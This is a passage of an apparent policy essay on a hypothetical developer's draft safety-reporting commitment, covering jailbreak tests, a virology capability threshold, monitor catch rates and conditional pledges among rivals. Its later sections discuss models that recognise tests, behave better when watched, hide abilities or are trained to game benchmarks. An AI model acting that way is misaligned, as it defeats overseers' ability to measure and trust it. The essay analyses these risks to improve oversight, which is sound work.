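| 9 February | Larkfield releases Wren 3 | All of Wren 3's scores, including both jailbreak tests |
| 12 February | Heron passes the threshold on a virology test | Nothing |
| 17 February | Larkfield finishes the other listed tests on Heron | Notice that an unreleased model has crossed the virology threshold, with the exact score marked as withheld |
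| 23 February | | The full report on Wren 3 |
| 29 March | | The full account of the virology result, with gaps marked |
| 28 April | | The reviewer's opinion on that account |
| 30 April | | The quarterly report on both models |
| 30 May | | The reviewer's opinion on the quarterly report |

Larkfield can't drop the old jailbreak test until 10 February, so it still has to run that test on Wren 3. The previous model failed one of the 1,000 prompts and Wren 3 failed none, so readers learn almost nothing from comparing them. On the new test, the previous model failed 190 prompts and Wren 3 failed 120, a difference of more than four standard errors. Anyone who sees Wren 3's 88% on the new test next spring will know that it was an improvement on the previous model's 81%, rather than a drop from the 100% Wren 3 scored on the old test.

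The virology notice gives the threshold and the average expert score, and states that Heron passed the threshold. It leaves out the questions, the exact score and the prompts that drew out the model's best work. The reviewer receives those three items with the notice. In the full account of 29 March, Larkfield explains what it did about the finding, for example whether it cut the number of staff with access. Larkfield must keep reporting even if it cuts that number to 20, because a model stays covered once it qualifies.

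The quarterly report contains Heron's other scores, which no release would have led Larkfield to publish. It also includes the partial results of a test of honesty in negotiations, which Larkfield abandoned after 60 of 400 runs because the grading software was counting silence as honesty. Readers may not learn much from these results, but they can see that Larkfield did not stop the test after a series of lies.

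If Larkfield had promised only to report on significant releases, the public would have received one report that quarter, on Wren 3, and would not have heard of Heron. Even under the full draft, readers have to take Larkfield's word that Heron's 26th user arrived on 18 January and not in November, though the reviewer can check the date against access logs.

### Training to the test and rushing to the deadline

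If the list is public, Larkfield's engineers know what to train for. They could raise a score by training the model on similar questions, but the model might be no safer in ordinary use. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether companies have simply taught their models to game alignment benchmarks.

The reviewer's fresh prompts should expose the cruder cases of training to the test. Suppose Wren 3 answers safely on 95% of the listed prompts but only 80% of the fresh ones, with 500 prompts in each set. The standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so chance cannot explain the 15-point gap. The fresh prompts might be harder, which the reviewer can check by running an older model, trained before Larkfield published the list, on both sets. If that model does equally well on each, training to the test is the most likely explanation. The reviewer needs new prompts every time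 because Larkfield can record any prompts sent through its servers.

Deadlines can also make staff hurry, as Anthropic said of its three-month interval. Larkfield's staff don't need to complete a full round of tests every quarter, because the quarterly report covers only finished tests and they can list a test as unfinished once. But they may still have to rush before a launch, because the draft requires all the listed tests to be complete by release day. If Larkfield tested after the launch, customers might discover the problems first. The ban on releases after a missed date could also tempt managers to publish a poor report on time, and the reviewer's opinion would be the only safeguard against that.

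### Rivals, attackers and lawyers

It would be good for rivals to learn some of what the reports contain. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who read competitors' system cards and risk reports for practical ideas on alignment training and monitoring, and she finds that these documents are rarely detailed enough to help much. Private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally difficult, so companies learn about each other's safety work mostly from published documents. Larkfield can still withhold trade secrets, though its reviewer may publicly disagree about what counts as one.

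An attacker who reads that 12% of jailbreaks succeed against a model learns that the model is worth attacking. This helps attackers little if the model is already released, because anyone can try the attacks, as FAR.AI did on Grok 4.5. The draft allows Larkfield to withhold the prompts that worked, but Larkfield should normally publish the success rate, because customers need it more than attackers do.

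The draft has no good answer to the objection that a full commitment would expose a company to legal risk. ITPro reports that when California sued OpenAI, the state's attorney general cited 80 losses of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI had disclosed them itself, though during an investigation rather than in a voluntary report. A cautious lawyer at another company could still conclude that it is safer to log fewer incidents. A precise promise adds to the risk, because a plaintiff can point to the exact clause that the company broke.

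Silence has legal consequences too. California also complains that OpenAI was not open enough, and SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But these consequences are less certain than those of a published admission. Legislators could reduce the problem by providing that a voluntary safety report is not by itself proof of fault, but Larkfield can't write that into its own promise.

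A commitment can make comparisons between developers fairer by requiring each to publish its monitors' catch rate along with its incident count. Suppose Larkfield reports 40 incidents in a quarter and a competitor reports five. If Larkfield's monitors caught 80% of planted examples and the competitor's caught 10%, the estimated total is 50 for each company (40 ÷ 0.8 and 5 ÷ 0.1). This estimate assumes that real incidents are as easy to catch as planted ones, which may well be false. But a reader who sees the catch rates as well as the counts is less likely to penalize Larkfield for having better monitors. If the competitor doesn't publish its catch rate, Larkfield will appear to have eight times as many incidents.

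### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that it is being tested, perhaps because the scenario is too tidy or the company in it does not exist, and behave better than it otherwise would. It might also hide an ability. Anthropic argued in its pilot report that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since a weak model gets fewer opportunities. METR disagreed, because a misaligned model might hold back until it had a better opportunity or mislead researchers about how fast its successors were improving.

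Developers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Suppose a model mentions in 300 of 1,000 runs that it may be in a test. It misbehaves in 3 of those runs (1%) and in 42 of the other 700 (6%). The overall rate is 4.5%, but 6% is a better estimate for ordinary use if the two groups of scenarios are otherwise alike. Larkfield could publish both figures.

The draft can't deal with a model that recognises a test and doesn't write it down. METR thought Opus 4 could do simple reasoning of this kind without leaving a trace, although it still agreed that the risk of sabotage was low. If a model did this, the 6% would also be too low, and fresh questions would not help if the model recognised those as a test too. Larkfield's duty to report incidents from internal use gives some independent evidence, since the model is doing real work, but only if monitors catch the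 behaviour.

### When one developer pays and its rivals do not

Larkfield would pay for the tests and reports and get the bad headlines, while competitors read its findings for free. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, suggests a conditional commitment for measures that cost a lot and achieve little if only one company takes them. The company promises to act once it has assurance that all the other leading developers will do the same, and it explains what would count as assurance.

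A hypothetical example shows why this can work. Suppose there are five developers, each developer loses 3 units by reporting in full, and each developer's reports are worth 1 unit to every developer, including itself.

| Developers that report | Gain for each one that reports | Gain for each one that does not |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 |
| Four | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 |
| All five | 5 − 3 = 2 | |

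With ordinary promises, no company wants to go first, because reporting alone would leave it at −2 units. Even if the other four report, the fifth does better by staying out (4 units) than by joining (2). If each promise takes effect only when all five companies have made it, a company that refuses gets nothing, because the other four don't report either. Joining is then worth 2 units to each company, and none risks reporting alone.

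The same condition lets one company block everyone. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and a developer that expects to gain nothing from openness could refuse here too. Larkfield could accept four out of five, but then the company that stays out gains 4 units again.

The wording of the condition also matters. Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge on outside evaluators, but thezvi judges that OpenAI's eventual agreements fall short of it. Larkfield should therefore require its competitors to adopt the same clauses, not just make a similar announcement. If all five companies waited for each other's first reports, none would ever start, so Larkfield shouldn't wait for them. It could begin when the other four have published the clauses and named their reviewers, and reserve the right to stop if one of them misses its first deadline.

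Most of the draft's clauses don't need to be conditional on the others joining. California already requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments at release, so a fuller report with marked gaps would add only a modest burden. Larkfield could commit to those clauses now and make only the reports on internal models conditional, since those are the most likely to help a competitor. However, the public would not hear about Heron until the others joined.
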